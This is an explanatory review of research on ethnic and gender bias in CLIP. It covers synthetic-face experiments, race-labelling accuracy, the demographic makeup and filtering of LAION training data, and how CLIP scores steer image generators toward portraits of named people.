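### Changing one feature at a time

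Two groups' photographs may score differently for reasons other than ethnicity. For example, people in one group may score higher with "friendly" only because they smile more in their photographs. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* by using an existing set of synthetic faces, which they call CausalFace.

The set starts from 100 computer-generated faces. Each face has six versions, a man and a woman for each of three groups (Asian, Black and White), which are otherwise as alike as possible, including in clothing and background. Each version comes in 30 pictures that change age, smile, lighting or head position one at a time, making 18,000 pictures in all. Human raters had checked that the changes worked equally well across groups.

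Hausladen and colleagues scored the pictures with words for traits such as warmth and competence, again using ViT-B/32. Even the neutral text "a photo of a person" scored higher with Asian women and lower with Black men than with the other groups. They therefore subtracted each picture's neutral score:

adjusted score = score with "a photo of a friendly person" − score with "a photo of a person"

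With this correction, Black women's faces had the lowest competence score of any group when they smiled least and the highest when they smiled most. Their competence score also fell more steeply with age than any other group's. Their warmth score was high in youth, dropped in middle age and recovered later, while White women's followed the opposite pattern.

Hausladen and colleagues then repeated the analysis on FairFace and UTKFace, two sets of ordinary photographs. The age patterns for Black women were no longer visible, and the groups overlapped much more. Hausladen and colleagues believe that uncontrolled differences in expression, lighting and pose hid the bias. This is plausible, because in CausalFace changing the smile altered the trait scores more than changing the age did, and changing the lighting altered them about as much. But the synthetic pictures could also have caused some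 of the pattern. For example, the Asian versions had the lightest backgrounds and the White versions the darkest.

Simpler differences remained in the ordinary photographs. The table gives average raw scores with positive trait words and the percentage of White faces for which CLIP preferred "person" to a text that specified their race.

| | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian faces, average score | 0.2407 | 0.2342 | 0.2268 |
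| White faces, average score | 0.2355 | 0.2307 | 0.2225 |
| Black faces, average score | 0.2322 | 0.2261 | 0.2193 |
| White faces, "person" preferred | 51% | 54% | 33% |

For Black and Asian faces, CLIP preferred "person" about 4% of the time or less in all three sets. The order of the average scores was also the same in each set. The average scores for Asian and Black faces differed by about 0.008. Because this gap is between scores for different pictures, it could affect a search or a fixed threshold, but not the choice between two names for one photograph.

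Hausladen and colleagues also found that trait scores differed more between two faces from the same group than between the Asian, Black and White versions of one face. Ethnicity is therefore far from the only thing that affects CLIP's scores. However, the different faces also had different hairstyles and backgrounds, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of facial identity.

### Detecting a smile or red hair

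In *COUNTERFACE*, Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026) tested whether CLIP detects particular features equally well in faces from eight groups. They used pairs of synthetic faces that differ in one feature, which they had built mainly to test face-recognition software. From each group they took 75 faces with a feature and 75 without it, and used CLIP to score how well each face matched texts such as "face with red lipstick".

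Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen face with the feature scores higher than a randomly chosen face without it. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Group | Smile | Red lipstick | Red hair | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 0.864 | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.983 |
| Asian women | 0.615 | 0.835 | 0.972 | 0.976 |
| Black men | 0.756 | 0.817 | 0.971 | 0.890 |
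| Black women | 0.710 | 0.740 | 0.921 | 0.988 |
| White men | 0.726 | 0.858 | 0.956 | 0.964 |
| White women | 0.711 | 0.834 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| Indian men | 0.792 | 0.880 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Indian women | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.961 | 0.997 |

CLIP detected red hair and masks well in almost every group and did worse on smiles and lipstick. No group had the lowest values for every attribute. Black women had the lowest values for lipstick and red hair, Black men for masks, and Asian women for smiles. The largest gap for smiles was between Asian women (95% confidence interval 0.522 to 0.700) and Asian men (0.801 to 0.915). These intervals don't overlap, so a combined figure for "Asian" faces would hide a substantial difference.

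Flaws in the pictures may account for some of these gaps. In a survey of the wider dataset, people judged that only 84% of the pairs cleanly changed a single feature. A fainter smile on the edited faces of Asian women would lower CLIP's result for them even if CLIP were unbiased. The test also compares raw scores between different faces, so differences in the faces' baselines reduce the AUC. Unlike Hausladen and colleagues, Ramesh and colleagues did not subtract a neutral score.

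Further training can also change which groups CLIP handles well. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) reports that CLIP models given further training told men from women in FairFace with an AUC of 99.8% for White faces and around 95% for Black faces. OpenAI's original model was slightly more accurate on Black faces than on White ones, although the two studies used different measures.

### Why results for White faces range from 58% to 97%

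*VariFace* includes a race-labelling test that seems to contradict OpenAI's test on FairFace, where CLIP had its worst result on White people. On the 48,000 celebrity photographs of Racial Faces in-the-Wild, CLIP correctly labelled 97.1% of Caucasian faces, 96.8% of Asian faces, 93.3% of African faces and 83.2% of Indian faces.

The list of labels is probably the main reason. FairFace has seven groups, including Latino and Middle Eastern, which CLIP could easily confuse with White. The *VariFace* test had only four labels. As an invented example, suppose a White man's photograph scores 0.250 with "White", 0.253 with "Latino", 0.249 with "Middle Eastern" and 0.220 with each of the other labels. With seven labels, "White" gets 29% of the probability, less than "Latino". With four labels that don't include "Latino" or "Middle Eastern", "White" gets 87% and ranks first.

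Other results with short lists support this. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 95.3% accuracy for CLIP on generated faces with four race labels. The researchers left out Middle Eastern and Latino because earlier studies found them easy to confuse with other categories. The correct labels also came only from the prompts, such as "a group of three Black women", and generators may produce unusually typical faces for such prompts. Results still vary with the pictures. In *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), CLIP's accuracy on race was 84.83% on a curated set of images in which it got every person's gender right.

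The wording of the prompt may also matter. *VariFace* used "A photo of a Caucasian face", and "Caucasian" almost always refers to ethnicity when it describes a person. "White" also describes shirts, walls and hair, so its embedding may be less specific. *VariFace* also averaged the probabilities for each photograph and its mirror image, which may have removed a few errors but can hardly explain a gap of almost 39 points.

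The photographs also differ. Selecting the Caucasian and African people in Racial Faces in-the-Wild with commercial software probably favoured clear cases, whereas FairFace contains mostly ordinary Flickr pictures. The two tests may also have used different CLIP models, but a weak image encoder is unlikely to explain the 58.3%, given how well OpenAI's trained classifier did with CLIP's image embeddings. Running one model on both datasets with both lists of labels would show how much each factor contributes, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

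*VariFace* also shows how easily the ranking of groups can change. Replacing each face's label with the most common label among the ten faces that a face-recognition model found most similar lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 89.4% for Caucasian faces and raised it from 83.2% to 89.2% for Indian faces. The gap between the two groups shrank from 13.9 points to 0.2, while overall accuracy rose only from 92.6% to 92.8%.

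### From labelling a group to naming a person

A model can be good at labelling race and still be bad at naming people. If it gave every East Asian woman the same embedding, it could label them all correctly but couldn't tell them apart. So CLIP's 96.8% accuracy on race labels for Asian celebrities isn't evidence that it can distinguish between those celebrities. The 58.3% for White faces doesn't show that CLIP has trouble naming White people either, because a caption can link a face with a name without containing the word "White".

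CLIP's ability to name a person depends on how similar its embeddings of different people are, compared with its embeddings of the same person in different photographs. Wolfe and Caliskan came closer to measuring this in their study of the plain "person" label, which also examined how similar the embeddings within each group are to one another. But a group whose members have similar embeddings is at a disadvantage only if the embeddings of each member's own photographs are not correspondingly closer together. Testing for that requires several photographs of each person, labelled by identity and ethnicity.

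The experiments on unnamed faces are more informative about scores, because differences between groups in the neutral score and the effects of lighting and pose should also appear in photographs of famous people. In CausalFace, raw scores were highest when a face looked straight at the camera and fell as the head turned. A group of politicians shown in official portraits could therefore score higher than a group shown in press photographs, even if CLIP recognised both equally well.

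The experiments also suggest that the ethnic makeup of the list of names may affect accuracy more for some groups than for others. CLIP seems to recognise a face as East Asian or Black more readily than as White. Replacing a mixed list with names from the person's own ethnic group could therefore lower accuracy more for a Korean actor than for a White one.

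## What the training data contain about different groups

CLIP learns names only from captioned pictures, so it may name a group's public figures less reliably if there are fewer such pictures of them on the web. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so researchers have studied open datasets instead, especially LAION-400M, whose makers imitated OpenAI's collection. They have counted people from different groups, but apparently no one has published a count of the captioned photographs of each group's public figures.

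### Why the number of pictures matters

Training pulls the embeddings of a picture and its caption together, so a name that appears in thousands of captions gets thousands of these adjustments. If a name appears only five times, CLIP may learn little about it beyond what it has in common with similar names, such as the sex or nationality it suggests.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how frequency affects accuracy for 4,029 concepts, mainly ordinary things such as birds, aircraft and foods. They compared how often each concept appeared in a CLIP model's training data with how well the model recognised it. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count:

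accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of matching pictures)

Every tenfold increase in pictures therefore adds the same number of points, b. The gap between two concepts with n₁ and n₂ pictures is b × log₁₀(n₁ / n₂), which depends only on the ratio of the counts. If the formula also holds for names and b is 10 points (an invented figure), a politician with 1,000 captioned pictures would lead one with 100 by 10 points. If both counts grew tenfold, the lead would still be 10 points. A larger dataset with the same makeup would raise accuracy for both politicians without narrowing the gap, at least until accuracy for the better-known one approached 100%.

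The trend remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures, so near-copies don't explain it.

They also ran a small test on portraits of people, using the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of 50,000 people in the public database Wikidata, only about 10,000 had names that appeared in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, a dataset of attractive web pictures. The researchers generated portraits of 360 of these people, and six volunteers compared them with real photographs. Likeness also rose with the logarithm of the number of captions containing the person's name, although other work on generators looks for a cut-off, called the imitation threshold. The test did not compare ethnic groups. Because it counted names as strings of text, it could also have mixed up people with the same name and missed alternative spellings.

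### Who appears in LAION-400M

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* covers the 376 million picture-caption pairs that researchers could still download in 2022. An object detector drew boxes around the people in the pictures, and the researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels. This left about 200 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. In a manual check of 200 pictures, the detector was right on 82.5%, missed somebody in 7.5% and drew a box around something other than a person in 10%.

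To label race or ethnicity, the researchers collected pictures whose captions contained a country name or ethnic term that suggested one of seven groups. Three multimodal models then labelled the people, and the researchers kept a label only if all three models agreed with the caption. This left 33.5% of the candidates for the Black group but only 2.7% for the Latino group. The researchers trained a classifier on 20,000 examples per group, plus 20,000 without clear cues, and applied it to every box.

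The classifier was therefore trained mostly on pictures of people whose looks AI models associate with their group. Still, on 648 test pictures, it agreed with human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.64 compared with 0.65).

The classifier labelled about 28% of the boxes White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black. It labelled more than half of the boxes unclear, so White people made up over 56% of the rest. The true share may be higher, because the classifier put White people in the unclear category more often than people from other groups.

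Other datasets have a similar makeup. In *Who's in and who's out?*, 66.8% of web pictures with a single face fell into the White group. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers labelled people in Conceptual Captions, and 62.5% of the labels were White.

Captions that name a country are also unevenly distributed. The table shows the five countries with the most pictures of people.

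| Country in caption | All pictures | Pictures with a person |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,674,653 | 603,457 |
| India | 1,591,710 | 601,939 |
| France | 1,713,622 | 469,266 |
| China | 1,779,961 | 421,725 |
| Japan | 1,037,322 | 339,600 |

India has almost as many pictures of people as the United States but more than four times the population. China has the most pictures overall, but fewer than a quarter of them show a person, perhaps because many captions mention China as the place where a product was made. Africa, South America and Southeast Asia have few pictures relative to their populations.

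None of these statistics gives the number of pictures per public figure, which matters more for recognising named people. A group with a quarter as many pictures and a quarter as many public figures as another would have the same number of pictures per public figure on average. A few heavily photographed athletes could also account for much of a group's total while its politicians hardly appear. The shares make it plausible, but don't show, that some groups have too few named photographs.

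### The words and topics that go with each group

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* also searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. Middle Eastern people's share of the people in the matching pictures was about three times their share of the whole dataset (206% larger), and Black people's share was 51% larger. The Southeast Asian, Latino and South Asian shares were 13% to 20% larger, while the White and East Asian shares were 22% smaller. Middle Eastern people also had the highest proportion of captions with a negative tone, at 40%.

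A crime word in a caption doesn't necessarily describe the person in the picture. The list includes "arrest", "suspect" and "corruption", which could appear in captions for photos of police officers, victims or politicians who campaign against bribery. "Battery" also matches captions about phones.

These counts also don't directly predict how CLIP behaves. On FairFace, OpenAI's CLIP gave crime-related labels to White faces more often than to those of any other group, though it wasn't trained on LAION-400M and the test used different labels.

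The topics of the pictures also differed between groups. AI-written descriptions of them linked Black men with basketball and American football, South Asian men with cricket and kabaddi, and Middle Eastern men with weapons and the military. White people were more associated with general topics such as health, ageing and pregnancy. If many named photographs of a group show athletes in uniform, CLIP could learn to link a person's name with the uniform as well as the face. It might then be worse at recognising that person in a plain portrait, but nobody appears to have tested this.

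The strongest evidence that such patterns shape CLIP concerns gender. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, researchers measured how often training captions containing the word went with pictures of women rather than men, and how much more closely CLIP matched the word with pictures of women than with pictures of men. A linear fit between the two measures explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% for two Stable Diffusion models.

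The same analysis was inconclusive for race because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. The 60% to 70% figure in the paper's abstract therefore does not estimate how much ethnic bias comes from the data.

### How CLIP selects its successors' training data

The makers of LAION-400M used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each picture matched its caption, and kept the pairs that scored above 0.3. For LAION-2B, a later English-language dataset, the threshold was 0.28. Developers have trained many open CLIP models on these two datasets, so scores from OpenAI's model partly determined which pictures and captions those models learned from.

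*Who's in and who's out?* repeated this filtering on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the raw web data of the DataComp project, and kept the 30% with the highest scores. The filter removed pictures from the Asian group most often and from the Black group least often. This ranking comes from about 11,000 pictures with a single face. The researchers assigned each face to a group by using CLIP's own embeddings to find the most similar portraits in the Chicago Face Database. The labels therefore depend on CLIP itself, which makes the comparison somewhat circular.

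The filter kept Black and Latino faces at higher rates than White ones, so it didn't simply favour the largest group. It also passed 35% of pictures of Black men and 29% of pictures of Black women, a difference hidden when men and women are combined.

Language made a larger difference. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed. The overall pass rate was 30%, which implies that about 20% of the other captions passed and that English rose to about 57% of the filtered data. Western European languages generally passed more often than non-Western ones. Pictures from American and British news sites passed more often than those from news sites elsewhere. This could affect names directly, because news captions often name politicians.

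Some of these gaps may come from differences in caption accuracy rather than bias in CLIP. Captions are more accurate on some websites than on others, and a good filter should keep more pictures from those sites. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate this effect from an effect of the group itself. When they looked only at English captions, the gap between Western and non-Western countries shrank but did not always disappear.

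A biased filter could widen gaps in name recognition from one model to the next. Suppose two politicians each have 1,000 captioned pictures on the web, and the CLIP model used as the filter recognises the first one's name better. If 60% of the first politician's pictures pass the filter and only 20% of the second's do, the next model trains on 600 pictures of the first and 200 of the second. With b at 10 points, as in the earlier example, its accuracy on the two would differ by 10 × log₁₀(3), or about 4.8 points, even though the web had the same number of pictures of each. Using the new model as the next filter could widen the gap again.

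No published study appears to have measured this effect. It is probably strongest for captions that contain little besides a name. A caption such as "senator speaking at a podium" can score well even if CLIP's training data contain no images of the senator.

### Captions and skin tone

Garcia and colleagues tested whether CLIP matches captions equally well to pictures of people with lighter and darker skin. For each picture in a subset of Conceptual Captions, CLIP ranked thousands of captions by score. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which the right caption came first or near the top.

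| Rank of the right caption | Lighter skin (3,166 pictures) | Darker skin (318 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30.2 | 31.1 |
| In the top 5 | 50.6 | 54.1 |
| In the top 10 | 59.9 | 62.3 |

CLIP did slightly better on darker skin. Garcia and colleagues suggest that captions often mention darker skin but not lighter skin, which gives CLIP an extra clue. This would fit CLIP's tendency to match White faces with the plain word "person". However, with only 318 pictures, the percentages for darker skin have a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance could explain the difference.

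The results by ethnicity are even less certain. CLIP ranked the right caption first for 30.6% of the pictures of White people and 21.4% (six of 28) of the pictures of Latino people, so three more correct rankings would have put the Latino group ahead.

The test also involves no names, because they were removed from Conceptual Captions. If captions tend to mention darker skin, that could even harm name recognition. When captions often call a woman a "Black actress" as well as naming her, CLIP can use the description to help pick the right caption, and so may learn her name less well. This is conjecture, and the extra words could equally do no harm.

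### More data and different data

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models of the same sizes, trained on LAION data. One of their measures was the racial skew in crime-related labels, which for two groups is the higher rate of such labels divided by the lower rate, minus one. A skew of 2 means that one group received the labels three times as often as the other. The table gives the average skew over all pairs of groups on FairFace and on PATA, a set of pictures of people in everyday scenes.

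| Model | Training data | FairFace | PATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 4.02 | 4.64 |

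Moving from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs increased the skew in three of four comparisons. At 400 million pairs, Al Sahili and colleagues' figures show lower skew on this measure for the LAION model than for OpenAI's in three of four comparisons. This mostly contradicts their conclusion that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION's also increases racial skew.

The measure is also unstable when the labels are rare. The larger OpenCLIP models gave crime-related labels to only 3% of FairFace faces. If one group's rate is 1% and another's is 5%, the skew is already 4. The results are good evidence that the choice of data matters, but they don't reliably show which dataset is fairer.

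The effect of more training data seems to depend on the model. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Birhane and colleagues (2024) tested 14 CLIP-style models and found that increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs made some large models more likely to label Black and Latino men "criminal" and some smaller models less likely.

Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested 43 CLIP models on 1,004 synthetic faces. People had rated each face on 34 attributes, such as age, happiness and trustworthiness. CLIP's scores were significantly closer to the human ratings for 17 attributes when it was trained on 400 million image-text pairs instead of 80 million. Increasing the training data to 2 billion pairs made little difference for most attributes.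 The exceptions included trustworthiness and sexuality, which people cannot see in a face.

CLIP also reproduced ratings of an attribute more closely when the raters agreed with one another. With more training data, CLIP thus seems to learn subtler associations that many people share, including prejudices.

More data could also help CLIP learn rarely mentioned names, since these are subtle associations too. Flores's test of politicians gives little sign of this, because the OpenCLIP model trained on 2 billion image-text pairs was hardly better on mayors than OpenAI's models. However, the models differed in more than the amount of training data. Neither Al Sahili and colleagues nor the study of facial impressions tested names.

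### How names could suffer unevenly

A shortage of captioned photographs is the best-supported explanation for a possible ethnic gap. Researchers have measured how the number of photographs affects name recognition and how far White people predominate in the data. It is still conjecture that equally famous people from different groups have different numbers of captioned photographs.

Filtering by language could create such a difference even if photographers covered everyone equally. Measurements show that captions in other languages pass the filter less often, and LAION-2B contains only captions that software identified as English. A Korean actor may have thousands of photographs captioned in Korean, but CLIP can't learn the English spelling of his name from them if the filter removes them. Language-detection software might also reject a caption that consists only of a Korean name in Latin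 letters. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that LAION-400M lacked some European actors who seemed unlikely to appear on English-language websites. Nobody appears to have measured how much name accuracy CLIP loses this way. The loss would depend more on language than on ethnicity, so it could affect a Polish actor but not a Black British one.

Names from other writing systems often have several English spellings. The Hong Kong actor Tony Leung also appears as Leung Chiu-wai, and as Liang Chaowei when writers use the Mandarin pronunciation. If 900 photographs were divided equally among three spellings, each would have 300. By the logarithmic formula, this would reduce accuracy as much as losing two-thirds of the photographs. The real loss may be smaller, because some spellings share parts and the photographs all show the same face.

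*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) examines how much misspellings, changes of case and paraphrases alter CLIP's ranking of pictures. It also notes that CLIP's text encoders do worse than ordinary language models on tests of language understanding, which makes it plausible that they struggle with unfamiliar spellings. It is still conjecture that transliteration affects how well CLIP recognises public figures.

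CLIP could also confuse people who share a name. Steve McQueen is the name of a White American actor and a Black British film director. CLIP has only one embedding for the name alone, and training moves it toward photographs of both men, probably most strongly toward the one with more captions. This could affect a group more if many of its members have the same full name, but common English names cause the same problem. Without a count of shared names among public figures, it is unclear which ethnic groups, if any, are affected more.

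CLIP's text encoder also splits words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so a common name may be a single piece while a rarer one becomes several. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, measured this for 5,748 American first names in three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. White people's names and men's names were more often a single piece. They also tested how 686 names affected which words led the models to wrong answers in questions about social situations. The results differed with the number of pieces, even among names associated with the same race and gender, and differed by race among names with the same number of pieces. The pattern was weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2 than in BERT.

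An and Rudinger did not test CLIP, so any effect of splitting names into pieces on CLIP's ability to recognise them is conjecture. Splitting need not be a disadvantage, because the encoder can combine the pieces, and an unusual combination may identify a person better than a common name does. Names with more pieces also tend to be rarer in training data, so CLIP's poor performance on them could come from a shortage of photographs rather than from the splitting.

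## How a CLIP score steers a generator toward a named person

When CLIP steers an image generator, a weak link between a name and a face can change the picture. The software searches the faces the generator can make for one that CLIP scores as a strong match for the name, but that face may not belong to the person named, or to any real person.

### StyleCLIP's objective

Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, combined CLIP with StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a latent code into a realistic face. Their simplest method starts from the latent code wₛ of an existing portrait and looks for a new code w that makes this sum as small as possible:

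D(G(w), t) + λ₁ × ‖w − wₛ‖ + λ₂ × [1 − R(wₛ, w)]

G(w) is the picture the generator makes from the code w, and t is the text. D is the CLIP distance, which is one minus the CLIP score. The second term measures how far the code has moved from its starting point. R is the similarity between the starting face and the new one, measured with the face-recognition model ArcFace, so the third term grows as the portrait looks less like the original person. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

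One step of the search goes as follows:

1. The generator turns the current code into a picture.
2. CLIP scores the picture against the text, and ArcFace compares the new face with the starting face.
3. The program adds up the three terms.
4. Working backwards through the networks, the program calculates how much a tiny change in each number of the code would change the sum. These rates of change form the gradient.
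5. The program moves the code a little in the direction that lowers the sum: new w = w − step size × gradient.

The networks stay fixed. Patashnik and colleagues repeated the step 200 to 300 times, which took about a minute and a half per edit.

The identity penalty discourages edits that turn the starting face into another person's. Suppose a change to the code raises the CLIP score with "Beyonce" by 0.03 and lowers the similarity with the starting face from 1 to 0.5. With λ₂ at 0.1, the first term falls by 0.03 but the third rises by 0.05, so the sum gets worse. With λ₂ at zero, the same change improves the sum, unless the distance penalty outweighs it. Patashnik and colleagues therefore lowered λ₂ for edits toward another person. The search never gives ArcFace a photograph of that person, so only CLIP provides information about the target's face.

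### Names as prompts

The prompts in *StyleCLIP* included Beyonce, Taylor Swift, Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Johnny Depp. For some of these edits, Patashnik and colleagues trained a "mapper", a set of small networks that learns one prompt and then predicts the change needed for any starting portrait. Across many portraits, the directions of these changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 for Beyonce and 0.77 for Taylor Swift, so each mapper changed different people's faces in much the same way.

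This similarity is not evidence that the mapper reached the right individual, since four hairstyle prompts, such as "Afro" and "Mohawk", had values of 0.82 to 0.84. If every edit ended at the same face, the directions should differ more, because the edits start from different places. For a rough estimate, suppose the starting codes lie at distance d from the average code, in unrelated directions, and the target lies at distance D. The expected cosine similarity between two edits is then D² / (D² + d²), which is 0.5 when D equals d and reaches 0.83 only when D is 2.2 times d. The edits for "Beyonce" may therefore mostly have added the same features to each face instead of turning it into hers.

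Patashnik and colleagues also tried a third method, which calculates a single direction for a prompt and applies it to every portrait. For "Trump", it captured general features such as blonde hair but not his identity, while the mapper came closer to his likeness. They judged this by eye and did not compare ethnic groups.

### Other ways CLIP enters image generation

Other systems use the same score with a different generator or search method. *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022) also follows gradients, for 400 steps, but its generator isn't limited to faces. *Generating Images from Caption and Vice Versa* (Galatolo, Cimino and Vaglini, 2021) used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It kept a collection of latent codes and repeatedly mutated and recombined the better ones over 500 generations.

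Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, give the formula by which CLIP can shift each step:

shifted mean = mean + s × Σ × gradient of [f(x) · g(c)]

The mean is the generator's prediction for the next, slightly cleaner picture, and Σ is the variance of that prediction. The bracketed term measures how well the current picture's embedding f(x) matches the caption's embedding g(c). A larger s gives CLIP more influence. Human judges preferred pictures made with classifier-free guidance to those made with CLIP guidance. Classifier-free guidance compares the generator's predictions with and without the caption and needs no CLIP score.

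CLIP can also choose among finished pictures. *clip2latent* (Pinkney and Li, 2022) kept the highest-scoring of 16 faces. Nichol and colleagues compared their model with pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E that CLIP had selected from 256 candidates. Selection helps only if at least one candidate resembles the named person. If one in 1,000 generated faces does, a batch of 16 contains a likeness 1.6% of the time and a batch of 256 about 23%.

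Many generators use CLIP's text encoder to encode the prompt. Stable Diffusion XL has two CLIP text encoders, according to *MagicNaming* (2024), and *ASemConsist* (2025) examined the CLIP text encoder in the later Stable Diffusion 3.5. These generators don't search for an image with a higher CLIP score, and they don't use CLIP's image encoder. They learn from their own training images which face to draw for a given text embedding, so they could learn to draw a face that CLIP's image encoder recognises poorly.

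### A name as a shared part and an individual part

A simple model shows how uneven name recognition could affect a guided portrait. It treats a name's embedding as the sum of two parts, one that fits anyone of the same perceived group, sex and apparent age, and one that fits only the individual.

Some evidence supports adding parts in this way. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) reports that embeddings of composite concepts are often close to a sum of one vector per factor. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) found that the text encoders of CLIP-like models are still highly additive. But in tests with coloured shapes, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) found that the pattern was more distorted in CLIP's image embeddings than in its text embeddings.

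Two experiments test names more directly. *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis* (2023) started with about 1,500 celebrity names and kept the 691 for which Stable Diffusion drew a consistent person. The average of their word embeddings, which are the inputs to CLIP's text encoder, still produced a face, and the method could describe new people as departures from that average. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) changed one layer of CLIP so that Elon Musk's name no longer matched his photographs. Other people's scores changed only slightly, which suggests that what CLIP has learned about one person is at least partly separable from what it has learned about others.

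In the model, the score of a picture with a name is:

score = a × x + b × y

Here a and b are the strengths of the shared part and the individual part in the name's embedding, while x and y measure how strongly the picture shows the corresponding features. An embedding has a fixed length, so a picture that shows more of one must show less of the other. The model expresses this as x² + y² = 1. The score is then highest when x and y are in the same proportion as a and b:

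x = a / √(a² + b²), y = b / √(a² + b²), highest score = √(a² + b²)

The table compares two invented names, A and B. CLIP has learned A's face well and B's poorly. Real photographs of both people have x = 0.8 and y = 0.6, and a typical member of the group has x = 1 and y = 0. The table's scores are low because, as Pinkney and Li note, even a well-matched text and picture typically score only 0.3 to 0.4.

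| | Name A | Name B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part (a) | 0.240 | 0.298 |
| Individual part (b) | 0.180 | 0.030 |
| Score of the person's real photograph | 0.300 | 0.256 |
| Score of a typical group member | 0.240 | 0.298 |
| Highest possible score | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Individual features (y) in the highest-scoring face | 0.60 | 0.10 |

For A, the highest-scoring face is as distinctive as A's real face. For B, it is almost exactly a typical face of the group, and it outscores B's real photograph. A search that started from a perfect portrait of B would make the likeness worse while raising the score. Both searches end at 0.300, so it is impossible to tell from the final score which portrait failed.

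A poorly learned name can score lower than this. If B's shared part were only 0.240, the highest possible score would be 0.242, and the highest-scoring face would still be close to typical.

CLIP could still pass a name test on B. If a rival name has the same shared part but belongs to someone else, B's name scores higher on B's real photograph by b × y, or 0.018, which gives odds of about 6 to 1 in its favour. For A, the difference is 0.108. CLIP passes a name test if the right name scores higher by any amount, but a guided portrait requires an individual part that is large compared with the shared part. Guidance could therefore fail for many people whom CLIP names correctly.

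If a group's public figures have fewer captioned photographs, their names may have smaller individual parts on average. Guided portraits of these figures would then tend to show the right ethnicity but the wrong person. Anyone who checked only the score and the apparent ethnicity would miss the error.

A large individual part can also distort a portrait. With a = 0.18 and b = 0.24, the best face has y = 0.8, above the 0.6 in the real photograph, so the search would produce a caricature. *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis* mentions exaggerated facial features in Stable Diffusion's celebrity portraits, although that generator uses CLIP only to read the prompt. If the individual part consists largely of a hairstyle or glasses, the facial likeness would be poor however large that part was.

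### High scores without recognition

An experiment on Indian food shows that a high CLIP score does not guarantee an ability to tell similar things apart. *LiteEmbed* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) adjusted CLIP's text embeddings for 80 dishes and left both encoders unchanged. The table shows the results as more training goals were added.

| Training goal | Average score with the right dish | Accuracy |
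|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 0.28 | 39.1% |
| Match photographs of the dish | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Also stay close to related categories | 0.48 | 52.6% |
| Also move away from similar dishes | 0.39 | 69.1% |

The first goal more than doubled the score but raised accuracy by only about 6 points. The embeddings had apparently moved toward features that many dishes share, such as a round shape and a golden-brown colour. The last goal lowered the score but raised accuracy the most. We would expect this pattern from the two-part model, although these results are for dishes rather than people.

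The same study tested whether CLIP could match pictures of 50 Korean celebrities to their names. Every candidate was Korean, so apparent ethnicity could not reveal the right name. The original CLIP model named 27.9% of the pictures correctly. Accuracy rose to 60.6% after Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi learned a new text embedding for each celebrity from four photographs. Much of the original failure therefore came from the names' embeddings, not the image encoder. The study had no comparable list of White celebrities, so the result doesn't show that accuracy differs by ethnicity.

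For some people, the problem can still lie in the image encoder. *Towards Identity-Aware Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2024) suggests that CLIP's image encoder likely fails to distinguish people in the same setting, because its training never required fine facial detail. If two faces have nearly the same embedding, no text embedding can steer a generator to one and away from the other.

### When the generator or the search fails

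A generator may be unable to produce the named person's face even if CLIP recognises it perfectly. Patashnik and colleagues warn that edits can't produce faces outside the generator's range, and that results may be poor in parts of the range it covers thinly. When Galatolo and colleagues gave a face generator the text "a blue car in the snow", one version of their search returned a man in the snow with a blue sweater.

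If the generator in the two-part model can't make a face with more than y = 0.2 of A's individual features, its best score for A is about 0.271, below the 0.300 of A's real photograph. For B, whose name is the problem, the guided face scores higher than the real photograph. Both portraits look generic, but comparing each one's score with that of a real photograph shows whether the generator or the name is the cause.

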